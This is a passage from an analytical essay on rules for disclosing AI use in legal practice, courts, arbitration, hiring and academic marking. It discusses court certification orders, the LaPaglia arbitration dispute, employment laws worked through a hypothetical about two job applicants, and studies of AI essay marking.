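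Other regulators have mostly left the decision to the lawyer. The guide from the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, lets them decide how much to tell clients and offers a sample AI notice for engagement papers or a firm's website. Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 explains how existing duties apply and creates no new ones, according to The National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). A website notice has the same weakness as the hospital's notice, "We may use artificial intelligence in your care".

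A New York City Bar committee wants one national framework for AI in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The framework would start from the principle that AI may assist legal work but cannot replace a lawyer's judgment.

For some tasks, regulators are moving from requiring disclosure to prohibiting AI use. The Florida Bar has proposed an advisory opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). If the bar adopts it, telling the client would not make it acceptable for a Florida lawyer to have an agent handle settlement talks. California lawyers have somewhat more latitude and may use agents for substantive work under meaningful supervision and review.

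### What courts require lawyers to disclose

In 2023, after lawyers in New York filed a brief citing invented cases, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas began requiring every lawyer appearing before him to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Other judges wrote their own versions, and two current ones show how much they differ.

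The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) applies to cases before Judge Nina Wang. Every filing must contain a certificate on the "use, or non-use, of generative AI", signed by everyone who helped to draft the filing. If AI drafted any of the language, even language that someone later edited, each signer must certify that the filer or another human personally reviewed it for accuracy. Signers must also certify that the citations refer to real cases.

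The other is a local rule that the Northern District of Texas, Starr's court, later adopted for all its judges. A brief must disclose the use of generative AI on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence", and the judge may direct the party to identify the parts that AI prepared (quoted in Yeary, 2026).

If the settlement talks fail and the lawyer reuses the chatbot's case summary in a motion, she and any colleague who helped draft the motion would have to sign the certificate in Judge Wang's Colorado court. They would have to sign even if none of them had used a chatbot. In northern Texas, she would add a heading to the first page to tell the judge that software was involved. The Colorado certificate does this too, but it also makes the signers responsible for checking the software's work.

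Both approaches depend on lawyers knowing what counts as using AI. Judge Vernon Broderick's order in New York refers to the "preparation" of a filing in one place and its "drafting" in another, and Ropes & Gray concludes that it could require disclosure of generative AI used at any stage except research. Judges in western North Carolina went further and required lawyers to certify that they had not used AI to prepare a brief, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Many research platforms and document systems include unlabeled AI, according to California's guidance. A careful lawyer could therefore unknowingly sign a false certificate.

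### Whether these orders are redundant

Critics argue that the orders add nothing to what lawyers already owe the court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a federal civil case certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Professional rules also forbid false statements to a court. Neither duty depends on who or what wrote the draft, so a false citation is a breach whether it came from a chatbot, a paralegal or the lawyer's memory.

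The New York state courts adopted this reasoning as policy. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since 1 June, courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI in their papers. They also should not require them to disclose it, because the existing duties apply to every submission. According to Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation*, the committee that recommended the policy called a disclosure mandate impractical and counterproductive.

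The policy still lets individual judges make their own rules, but encourages those who do to adopt a model text. Under the model text, anyone who uses AI must carefully review the paper and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. Signing the paper certifies that this review took place. Justice Nancy Bannon had already adopted a stricter rule requiring filers to certify that they had either used no AI or checked everything it produced.

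Some federal judges reached New York's conclusion earlier. The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided in 2024 not to adopt a proposed certification rule. Judge Gabriel Fuentes, in Chicago, withdrew his disclosure order after finding it unnecessary and slightly burdensome. The bankruptcy court in Manhattan warns lawyers that AI may produce inaccurate content and reminds them to verify it, but does not require them to disclose that they used AI, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

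The orders can still be useful as reminders, even though the redundancy argument proves that they create no new standard of accuracy. Lawyers kept filing invented cases after 2023, even though the duty to check was already clear. People who represent themselves may never have heard of Rule 11, and a certificate shows them the duty when they file. A court may also find it easier to punish a false certificate than to decide whether a careless citation was unreasonable.

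Those benefits come from the promise to check, though, and a court can require that without asking about AI. Disclosure of AI use was more informative when few lawyers used it, because a judge could look harder at the briefs that mentioned it. Once most briefs include the disclosure, it no longer helps a judge identify the reliable ones. It may also lead a judge to distrust a brief that its author checked thoroughly. A judge also has much less reason than a client to care who first thought of an argument, because the client relies on the lawyer's opinion while the judge reads the cases and reaches an independent conclusion.

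### The rules in late 2026

The newest rules mostly require verification. The sources for the table are the New York order, State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*, Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) and Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026).

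| Court that acted in 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New York state courts | Existing duties apply; judges who want an AI rule should use the model, which requires review |
| Florida Supreme Court | A lawyer's signature on a pleading represents that she has verified the legal authorities |
| Connecticut state courts | Filers independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced |
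| Cherokee County Superior Court, Georgia | Filers attach a disclaimer when they have used AI |
| Tenth Circuit | Filers certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations |

The Tenth Circuit posted its rule on 20 November. From the start of 2027, it may respond to a violation by refusing to consider the affected issue, striking the document, or ruling against the appeal. Henderson reports that the number of cases with invented citations has fallen worldwide this year, which the researcher Damien Charlotin attributes to greater awareness and better models. If the decline continues, the argument for special rules will weaken, although a rule on quotations would still catch mistakes people make without AI.

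Some disclosure rules remain, including the Colorado and Texas texts. In Kansas, Shawnee County District Court's *Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) requires a first-page notice and a certificate of accuracy. By contrast, an October 2026 guide for New York attorneys confirms that they need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). A lawyer with cases in several states has to look up each court's rule, and sometimes each judge's.

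Everyone has time to check a written brief, but not an answer given in oral argument. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) describes a judge who caught a lawyer using a chatbot to answer questions during a hearing. The judge has barred lawyers from relying on AI for real-time answers in her court. A disclosure rule would not have helped much, because even if the judge had known that the answer came from software, the lawyer would have had no chance to verify it before giving it.

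### An arbitrator accused of using ChatGPT

Unlike a lawyer, who argues for one side, a judge or arbitrator decides the case. If they let AI decide it, the parties lose that person's own judgment, which checking the citations cannot restore. John LaPaglia complained that an arbitrator had done this. Arbitrators are private decision-makers, and courts rarely overturn their rulings.

LaPaglia, who used the game store Steam and developed small games for it, had brought an antitrust claim against its owner, Valve. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, ruled for Valve in January 2025, 15 days after the final briefs and over the holidays, according to Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. That April, LaPaglia asked a federal court in San Diego to set the award aside. He alleged that Saydah had told the parties he used AI to write articles and wanted to decide quickly because he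 had a trip to the Galápagos, according to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025).

The petition, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), also pointed to odd passages in the award. One referred to "horror elements" in Roblox, which LaPaglia's lawyers described as a children's game with no such elements. Others concerned a partnership between Sony and Microsoft and competition in China. According to the petition, none of this was in evidence and the award gave no source for it. A law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a human or AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and its answer suggested AI.

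The arbitration agreement gave the power to decide to "a neutral arbitrator", who had to supply a written decision with reasons. LaPaglia argued that by letting AI find the facts in his place, Saydah had exceeded the authority the parties gave him. LaPaglia's lawyers relied on *Move, Inc. v. Citigroup Global Markets* (2016), in which a federal appeals court set aside an award after learning that one of the arbitrators was an unqualified impostor, because nobody could determine how far he had influenced the others.

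That precedent would be very useful to people who complain about AI. Lack of proof usually defeats a patient's claim over undisclosed AI, but in *Move* the impossibility of proof helped the complainant. However, the court in *Move* knew that the impostor had sat on the panel, while LaPaglia first had to show that Saydah had used AI at all.

LaPaglia's evidence that the arbitrator had used AI was thin. The remark about articles, the speed of the decision and the uncited facts are suspicious, but a tired human arbitrator can also add things he half remembers. ChatGPT's opinion is almost no evidence, since chatbots cannot reliably recognise their own writing. Valve called that opinion the only purported evidence. It added that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer over citations invented by AI, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that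 did not contain it.

In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition without reaching the merits, because the case raised no federal question and the amount in dispute fell short of the $75,000 otherwise needed for jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. The decision therefore gives no guidance on whether an arbitrator may let AI draft an award, or whether the parties must be told.

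LaPaglia might have had a simpler complaint that did not depend on AI. An arbitrator who relies on facts from outside the record denies the parties a chance to answer them, whether he got them from a chatbot or a newspaper. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines take this approach. They don't require general disclosure of AI use, but arbitrators must not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, where practical, letting them comment. If Saydah had sent the Roblox passage to both sides before ruling, LaPaglia's lawyers could have corrected it.

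The American Arbitration Association, which administered LaPaglia's case, issued guidance in March 2025, two months after the award. The association asks arbitrators to disclose any use of generative AI that materially affects the process or their reasoning. Britain's Chartered Institute of Arbitrators encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using it. Early notice is easy in arbitration because the parties already agree on much of the procedure. Since November 2025, the American association has also offered an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, with a human arbitrator reviewing the result. Parties who choose that service know in advance that AI will be used, and LaPaglia says he did not.

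### Two withdrawn rulings and the guidance for judges

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors typical of AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix, in an opinion that misdescribed several earlier cases and included quotations that did not exist. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

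Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October. In New Jersey, a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of Neals's chambers. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Each judge wrote that the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

Judges have long let clerks write first drafts without telling the parties which clerk wrote what. Litigants accept this because the judge decides the case and adopts the words. On that view, both judges' main failure was not checking the drafts, rather than not disclosing AI use, since a draft written by a clerk alone would have needed the same checking. Neals also could not have disclosed AI use he did not know about. A rule requiring judges to inform the parties would therefore also have to require clerks and interns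 to tell the judge.

Lawyers in the two cases found the errors without any notice of AI use, because judges publish their reasons and anyone can look up a citation. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* includes advice on spotting possible AI use in opinions. But these checks catch only errors that leave traces. If a judge asked a chatbot which of two witnesses was more believable and then wrote a careful opinion in her own words, the losing party would find nothing to check. That use affects the judgment far more than a drafting tool does, and only the judge could reveal it.

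The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 advises judges not to delegate core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and to consider whether to disclose their use of it. Guidance for judges in England and Wales is less favourable to disclosure, because judges there do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. This is Cohen's inputs argument applied to courts, and it is convincing for legal research that the judge has verified. It is much less convincing for a chatbot's assessment of the witnesses, because the parties went to court to have a judge make that assessment.

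New York's October 2025 AI policy for its judges and court staff covers court-related work on any device, including personal ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025). It also warns about fabricated and biased output. Such rules protect the parties only if people follow them, and the intern in New Jersey broke one that was already in place.

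## Hiring: notice to applicants who cannot easily refuse

Litigants are entitled to a decision made by their judge, but job applicants have no similar right against private employers. A company can fill a vacancy by interview, written test or personal recommendation, as long as it does not discriminate unlawfully. Recruiters work for the company and, unlike doctors with their patients, have no professional duty to act in applicants' interests.

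Informed consent is a poor model for hiring because an applicant who refuses the software may lose the chance at the job. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has required notice and an explanation since 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update*. It also requires the applicant's consent before AI evaluates a recorded interview, but the employer does not have to offer another kind of interview to people who refuse. European data protection authorities doubt that consent to an employer's request is freely given, because people fear the consequences of refusing.

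Notice is useful even to applicants who cannot easily refuse. Someone with a stammer who knows that software will score a recorded interview can ask for an adjustment before the recording. Someone who knows that software read their résumé can check whether it did so correctly. Applicants can't challenge a system that may mark down older people until they know it exists.

### One vacancy, 500 applicants

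Suppose a company advertises for a warehouse manager and receives 500 applications. Software scores and ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top 50 and rejects the rest unread. Owen came 212th because the software misread a date on his résumé and recorded a two-year gap in employment. His rejection was AI-made, because the recruiter never read his application. Lena came 31st, and the recruiter turned her down after seeing her rank and reading her résumé, so her rejection was AI-shaped.

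The company could describe both decisions as its recruiter's. Whether it must tell Owen and Lena more depends on where they live and on a few words in each law.

| Rule | Words that trigger it | Notice beforehand | What a rejected applicant can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | At least ten business days before use, to city residents | The type and source of the data, and how long the employer keeps it |
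| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments (January 2026) | "influence or facilitate", in draft rules | Yes, with details left to the rules | No explanation, but the applicant can bring a discrimination claim |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027) | "materially influence" | Before use; a prominent public notice is enough | The AI's role, correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
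| California privacy regulations (January 2027) | "substantially replace" | At or before collection of the data | The output and how the employer used it; sometimes a human appeal |
| GDPR, Article 22 (2018) | "based solely on automated processing" | When the employer collects the data | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| EU AI Act (December 2027) | "make decisions or assist in making decisions" | Yes, that the system is in use | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

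### Decisions that nobody reviewed

California's regulations have the narrowest trigger of the American rules. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that software "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The recruiter probably passes this test for Lena, but not for Owen, because she never looked at his application.

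The same software therefore falls under the rules for 450 applicants and perhaps not for the other 50. Since the company can't know which group each applicant will be in, it would have to notify all 500 by the time it collects their applications. The notice must explain how the system works, what part a human plays and how the company would decide about someone who opts out. The rules don't cover many smaller employers, because they apply only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, have data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

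Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, that would let a company buy scores from a vendor, have a recruiter click "reject", and say that a human decided. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, since the lender doesn't know how the score was produced and the agency would not have to tell her.

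The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning fits a vendor that ranks applicants for an employer. Owen's case is easy because the company used only the ranking. Lena's depends on how much the recruiter relied on the number 31, which she cannot know. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency has told one company that an AI tool for screening applications needs real human review before the company switches it on. Spain's new decree on workplace algorithms would not help Owen or Lena, since it covers people who are starting or already have a job.

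Article 22 has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary to enter into a contract. European regulators' guidance accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need an automated first sift. That need is much harder to argue for 500 applications, which a recruiter could read in about 17 hours at two minutes each. Even if the exception applies, the company has to let Owen put his case to a person and contest the result.

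### Decisions that software influenced

Local Law 144 covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (AGORA, *NYC Local Law 144*). The city's 2023 rules narrowed that phrase to employers that rely on the score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. A company whose recruiter treats the score as one consideration among several could argue that the law does not apply to Lena. But the score alone decided which 50 applications the recruiter opened, so notifying every applicant who lives in the city is safer.

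The New York notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, which is more useful than only disclosing that AI is involved. It can appear on the company's jobs page. Applicants must be able to request a different selection process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to provide one. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and few employers appear to have complied. In principle each missing notice is a separate violation, so a company that failed to notify 200 city residents on one day could owe up to $100,000.

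The Colorado General Assembly chose a lower threshold in *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced a 2024 act on discrimination by high-risk AI, SB 24-205, before that act took effect. Under the new act, software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people or constraining the choice. Owen's case plainly fits this definition.

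Lena's case is harder, and the Colorado Department of Law asked the public for help with cases like it. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible tests. The first would have excused a company only if the software's effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so the rank would count even if the recruiter gave more weight to the résumé. The second would have excused a company if the software was not a substantial factor, so the company would have a decent argument that the recruiter's own reading outweighed the rank.

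The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes their presumption that a rank or score influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while making the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree. I think this is the most important idea in any of these laws.

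This is better than asking whether a human was present, because Lena could never prove from outside the company how much her rank mattered, while the company can keep records that show it. Under the August proposals, one way to rebut the presumption was for the decision-maker to record a judgment before seeing the software's output, a safeguard that would also work for a radiologist.

Colorado's rules don't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human to review. If the company had used software only to write a three-line summary of each résumé, without a score, it would probably not have to notify applicants. The recruiter might still reject Lena because the summary left out her forklift licence. The Royal College of Physicians raised the same problem with AI scribes that summarise.

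Illinois may end up with the broadest notice requirement. Since January 2026, its employers have been liable if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026). They must also give notice when they use AI for employment decisions, but legislators left "the circumstances and conditions that require notice" to later rules, as quoted in the National Law Review. An early draft of those rules covered both applicants and employees whenever AI is used to "influence or facilitate" a decision, according to ISACo's *Navigating the Future of Fair Hiring* (2026). The state formally proposed rules in May and took comments until 29 June, according to the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act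 103-0804)* (2026). Employers would have to describe how they use AI and what kinds of data it draws on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

Owen and Lena would both get that notice. Someone whose interview an AI assistant merely scheduled might get it too, since scheduling arguably "facilitates" hiring. With a trigger that broad, employers don't have to argue about how much the AI influenced a decision, but applicants who see the same notice on every vacancy will learn little from it.

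The EU's AI Act is nearly as broad. It classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and employers must tell applicants if such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. If a rejection rested on the system's output and significantly affected the applicant, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027.

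### What Owen can do about the misread date

A person could fix the factual error in Owen's case in a minute, if Owen knew about it. In New York City he can write to the company and learn within 30 days what type of data the tool collected and where it came from. Local Law 144 gives him no right to his score, the reason for it or a second review, so he would probably never hear about the gap.

In California he could ask for the output itself and an account of how the system processed his information, which might reveal the mistake. He is less certain to get someone to act on it. Businesses generally must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception for hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job, work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate, and most makers of ranking software would say their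 product qualifies.

Colorado is the only one of the three where Owen would hear from the company without asking. Within 30 days of rejecting him, the company must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language, and explain his rights. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a reference to "internal standards or policies" would not be a sufficient reason. If a score was a principal reason, the letter would have to state the score and the personal data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, an employer that uses software to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews would have to notify the other 77.

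Owen could then have the date corrected. The act does not let him correct scores, opinions or predictions, but under the draft the company would have to repeat the decision using the right data. He could also ask for a human review, which the act requires "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. The draft added that the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision. It also barred automated tools from helping with the review and gave the company 45 days to answer.

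By then the company has probably hired someone else. The draft would have paused a rejection "where possible" during a review, but a company with one vacancy will rarely hold it open for everyone it turned down. The correction may help Owen more the next time he applies to the company, or to another that buys the same software.

Businesses object to the cost. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions went beyond the act and were unworkable in practice, and asks that businesses get at least twelve months after publication to comply. The objection has some force for human review, which takes a trained person's time, but much less for the letters, because a company that can rank 500 people automatically can also automatically email 450 of them.

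Owen can't sue under the Colorado act, which only the attorney general can enforce. In Illinois he could file a charge or go to court under the Human Rights Act, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. But a misread date is not discrimination unless the software misreads some groups' résumés more often than others'.

### "Solely" and "primarily" in California dismissals

A law that regulates only decisions made "solely" by software is easy for employers to avoid, since almost any click by a manager makes the decision partly human. California's SB 947, which covers discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027, addresses this with two thresholds. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, it must have a human corroborate the output and must disclose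 that reliance to the employee in a separate written notice when it announces the decision.

Suppose the warehouse hires Lena after all, and a year later software flags her as its least productive manager. If the company dismisses her on the flag alone, it breaks the law even if it gives her notice. If the flag is the main reason, someone has to check it, and the company must tell her that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. She can also ask for a description of her own data. If the flag only prompted a manager to look into her work, and he independently found serious problems in it, the company owes her no notice under the act.

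The act does not define "primarily", so employers will be tempted to describe the software as one factor among many. The act partly counters this by requiring an employer shown to have used such a system to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The corroboration requirement offers less protection because the human may use the same data that produced the output. A reviewer could confirm that Lena's scanner recorded few pallets without learning that the scanner was broken.

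None of this protects applicants. An earlier bill by the same senator, Jerry McNerney, also covered hiring and promotion, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even innocuous tools, HR Dive reported. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes the narrower version as the first law of its kind in the country. Californians dismissed with the help of software will therefore get a letter about it, but rejected applicants will have to ask whether software was involved.

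### Whether a hidden score is a consumer report

Applicants may already have stronger rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress passed partly because companies were selling secret files on people. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and another job seeker sued Eightfold, a company whose software scores applicants for large employers. They allege that, without applicants' knowledge, Eightfold gathers information about them and gives employers a score from zero to five for how well each one matches the job. They argue that each score is a consumer report under the Act.

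The act defines a consumer report broadly enough to make this plausible. The definition covers information that bears on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics, if a consumer reporting agency supplies it for use in employment decisions. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information, for a fee, to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs claim that Eightfold does this for employers, much as a credit bureau does for lenders.

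If a court accepts that, Owen would be much better protected. The company would have to tell him about the score in a separate document and get his written permission before obtaining it. Before rejecting him because of the score, the company would have to send him a copy and a summary of his rights. He could then dispute the two-year gap with the vendor, which would have to investigate, and he could sue over violations himself. He would have little choice about giving permission, because an employer can turn away applicants who refuse. The advance copy would help him more, because it would reach him while the job might still be open.

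The theory is weakest on whether the vendor supplies reports or only software. An employer that runs its own applicants' résumés through licensed software looks more like someone using a spreadsheet than a customer of a credit bureau. The analogy with a credit file gets stronger as a score depends more on information the applicant never submitted. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also draws on outside sources such as social media. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it works with data that candidates share or its customers provide.

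In 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that took a view close to the plaintiffs', but it withdrew the guidance the following year. Colorado's August draft also assumed that some hiring software uses consumer reports. In its example of the 77 rejected applicants, the employer could use its federal notice to meet the state's requirements if it added anything else the state law requires.

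### How applicants behave when they know

Telling applicants that AI will assess them can change how they present themselves. Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse studied this effect in 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants, published in PNAS in 2025. People who believed that AI would assess them emphasised their analytical qualities and played down their intuition and emotions, compared with people who expected a human assessor. The researchers traced this to a common belief that AI values analytical traits most. The effect shrank when they prompted participants to question that belief.

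This matters for a job like the warehouse manager's, which depends on calming angry drivers as well as planning shifts. An applicant who assumes that software rewards logic may leave out the experience that would have raised her score, and the employer may then hire someone who guessed better. The employer also gets a less accurate picture of everyone who adjusted their answers to suit the software.

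These findings give employers only a weak reason to keep quiet, because many applicants now assume that software will read their applications whether or not anyone tells them, and silence leaves them to act on the same guess. The findings count more heavily against vague notices, such as "We may use AI to assess your application", which prompt the belief without correcting it. Local Law 144 does better by requiring employers to name the qualifications and characteristics being assessed. The warehouse company could write: "Software will rank your application on management experience, safety training and how you have handled staff and customers. A recruiter will read the top 50." Lena would know what to include, and Owen would know that an error in his dates could mean that nobody read his application.

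## Grading: what students should be told about AI marking

A teacher who gives an essay 58 is making a statement about the essay, whereas an employer who rejects an applicant has only chosen someone else. Employers and other universities may rely on the grade years later without having read the essay. Whether teachers can use AI in marking without disclosing it depends on what they are claiming when they give a grade.

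### What a grade claims

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. The assessor judges what a learner has shown against set criteria. Markers are also trained to apply the mark scheme, according to *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual. Some systems accept an approved process in place of a person, such as a scanner marking a multiple-choice test. A grade therefore implies that a qualified person, or a process the institution has approved, judged the work against stated criteria.

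A mark is supposed to mean that a qualified person or an approved process judged the work against the criteria. When a teacher uses AI without telling students, the work may still be judged against the criteria, because the teacher can give the software the rubric, and the mark may even be right. But if the teacher never read the essay and the school hasn't approved the software for marking, neither a qualified person nor an approved process judged it. The student can't tell this from the mark.

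AI marking affects students' right to complain in England and Wales. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews complaints against universities, can't consider matters of academic judgement, meaning decisions for which an academic expert's opinion is essential. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. A student can't argue that a 58 should have been a 62, but can argue that no expert decided on the 58, because that is a question of fact.

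Complaints about AI marking are hard to win on suspicion alone. An MBA student complained to an adjudicator that AI had written their dissertation feedback, which the university denied. The adjudicator found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than an AI-detection tool's result. Students will usually need the university to tell them how it marked their work before they can challenge the use of AI.

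### When AI drafts the comments

Marie found her professor's exchange with ChatGPT alongside her A and concluded that the professor had not read her essay. The professor told her in a Zoom meeting that she read students' essays and used ChatGPT as a guide. The university permitted this, according to The Boston Globe, but its guidance for staff forbids using such tools "in place of authentic, human-centric feedback". If the professor's account is accurate, the grade was a qualified person's judgment of the essay, as it appeared to be.

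Marie had no reason to contest an A. But comments are also advice about the next essay, and she could reasonably have given less weight to praise from a chatbot told to be really nice. She might have asked for the professor's own opinion. After a second professor appeared to use ChatGPT for feedback, Marie moved to another university.

If a teacher writes blunt notes and has a chatbot make them kinder, she is using AI to assist her judgment, and the student loses little by not knowing. But if she asks the chatbot what is wrong with the essay, she has let it shape the comments, even if she chose the mark herself. A sentence on the course page would be enough to disclose this: "I read every essay and set the mark, and ChatGPT helps me draft the comments." Students would then know to ask about a comment that puzzled them.

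### When AI proposes a mark and the teacher confirms it

The student's interest here depends partly on how good the proposed marks are. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reports how three models marked 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. The researchers gave the models no sample essays, much as if a lecturer had simply prompted a chatbot. The table shows how often each model gave the same degree class as the human marker on the 608 assignments kept for the final test.

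| University | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 55% | 62% | 59% |
| Nottingham | 48% | 57% | 48% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 37% | 34% | 35% |

These figures are weaker than they look. Human markers had given an upper second (a mark in the 60s) to 53% of the Cambridge assignments and 36% of the Manchester ones. Someone who gave every assignment an upper second without reading it would have done almost as well as the models at Cambridge and just as well at Manchester.

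The models did better at ranking assignments. GPT-5.4's marks at Cambridge had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human marks, within the range of 0.47 to 0.93 that earlier studies found between pairs of human markers. At the other two universities, no model reached 0.47.

All three models also pulled marks towards the low 60s. On average, they overmarked work that had earned less than 50 by nearly 12 marks and undermarked first-class work (70 or above) by nearly 12. Averaging the three models' marks didn't solve this, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Overall they marked slightly lower than people did, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study that found the opposite, so a teacher can't assume that AI marks will be too high or too low.

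AI did much better in an exam with short answers and a detailed mark scheme. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on handwritten computer graphics exams, in a mixture of Arabic and English, at a Saudi university. The software took about 45 minutes to mark 60 scripts. On the 20 scripts used for comparison, its total differed from the lecturer's by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20, and the correlation was 0.97. It was least reliable on drawings, and it sometimes gave credit for keywords when students had not shown that they understood the concept. AlGhamdi was the only human marker, so the study can't show whether a second examiner would have agreed with the lecturer or the AI.

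Corsi and colleagues tested the same Claude model, so the gap between the two results probably has more to do with the task than the software. Newer models may narrow it. But no model or prompt was best at all three British universities, so a good result on one course is weak evidence about another.

Suppose Hannah's essay deserves 74, a First. The software proposes 62, and her tutor, who has sixty essays to mark, reads hers quickly and settles on 64. The tutor's review is supposed to catch this sort of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested such reviews on 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had.

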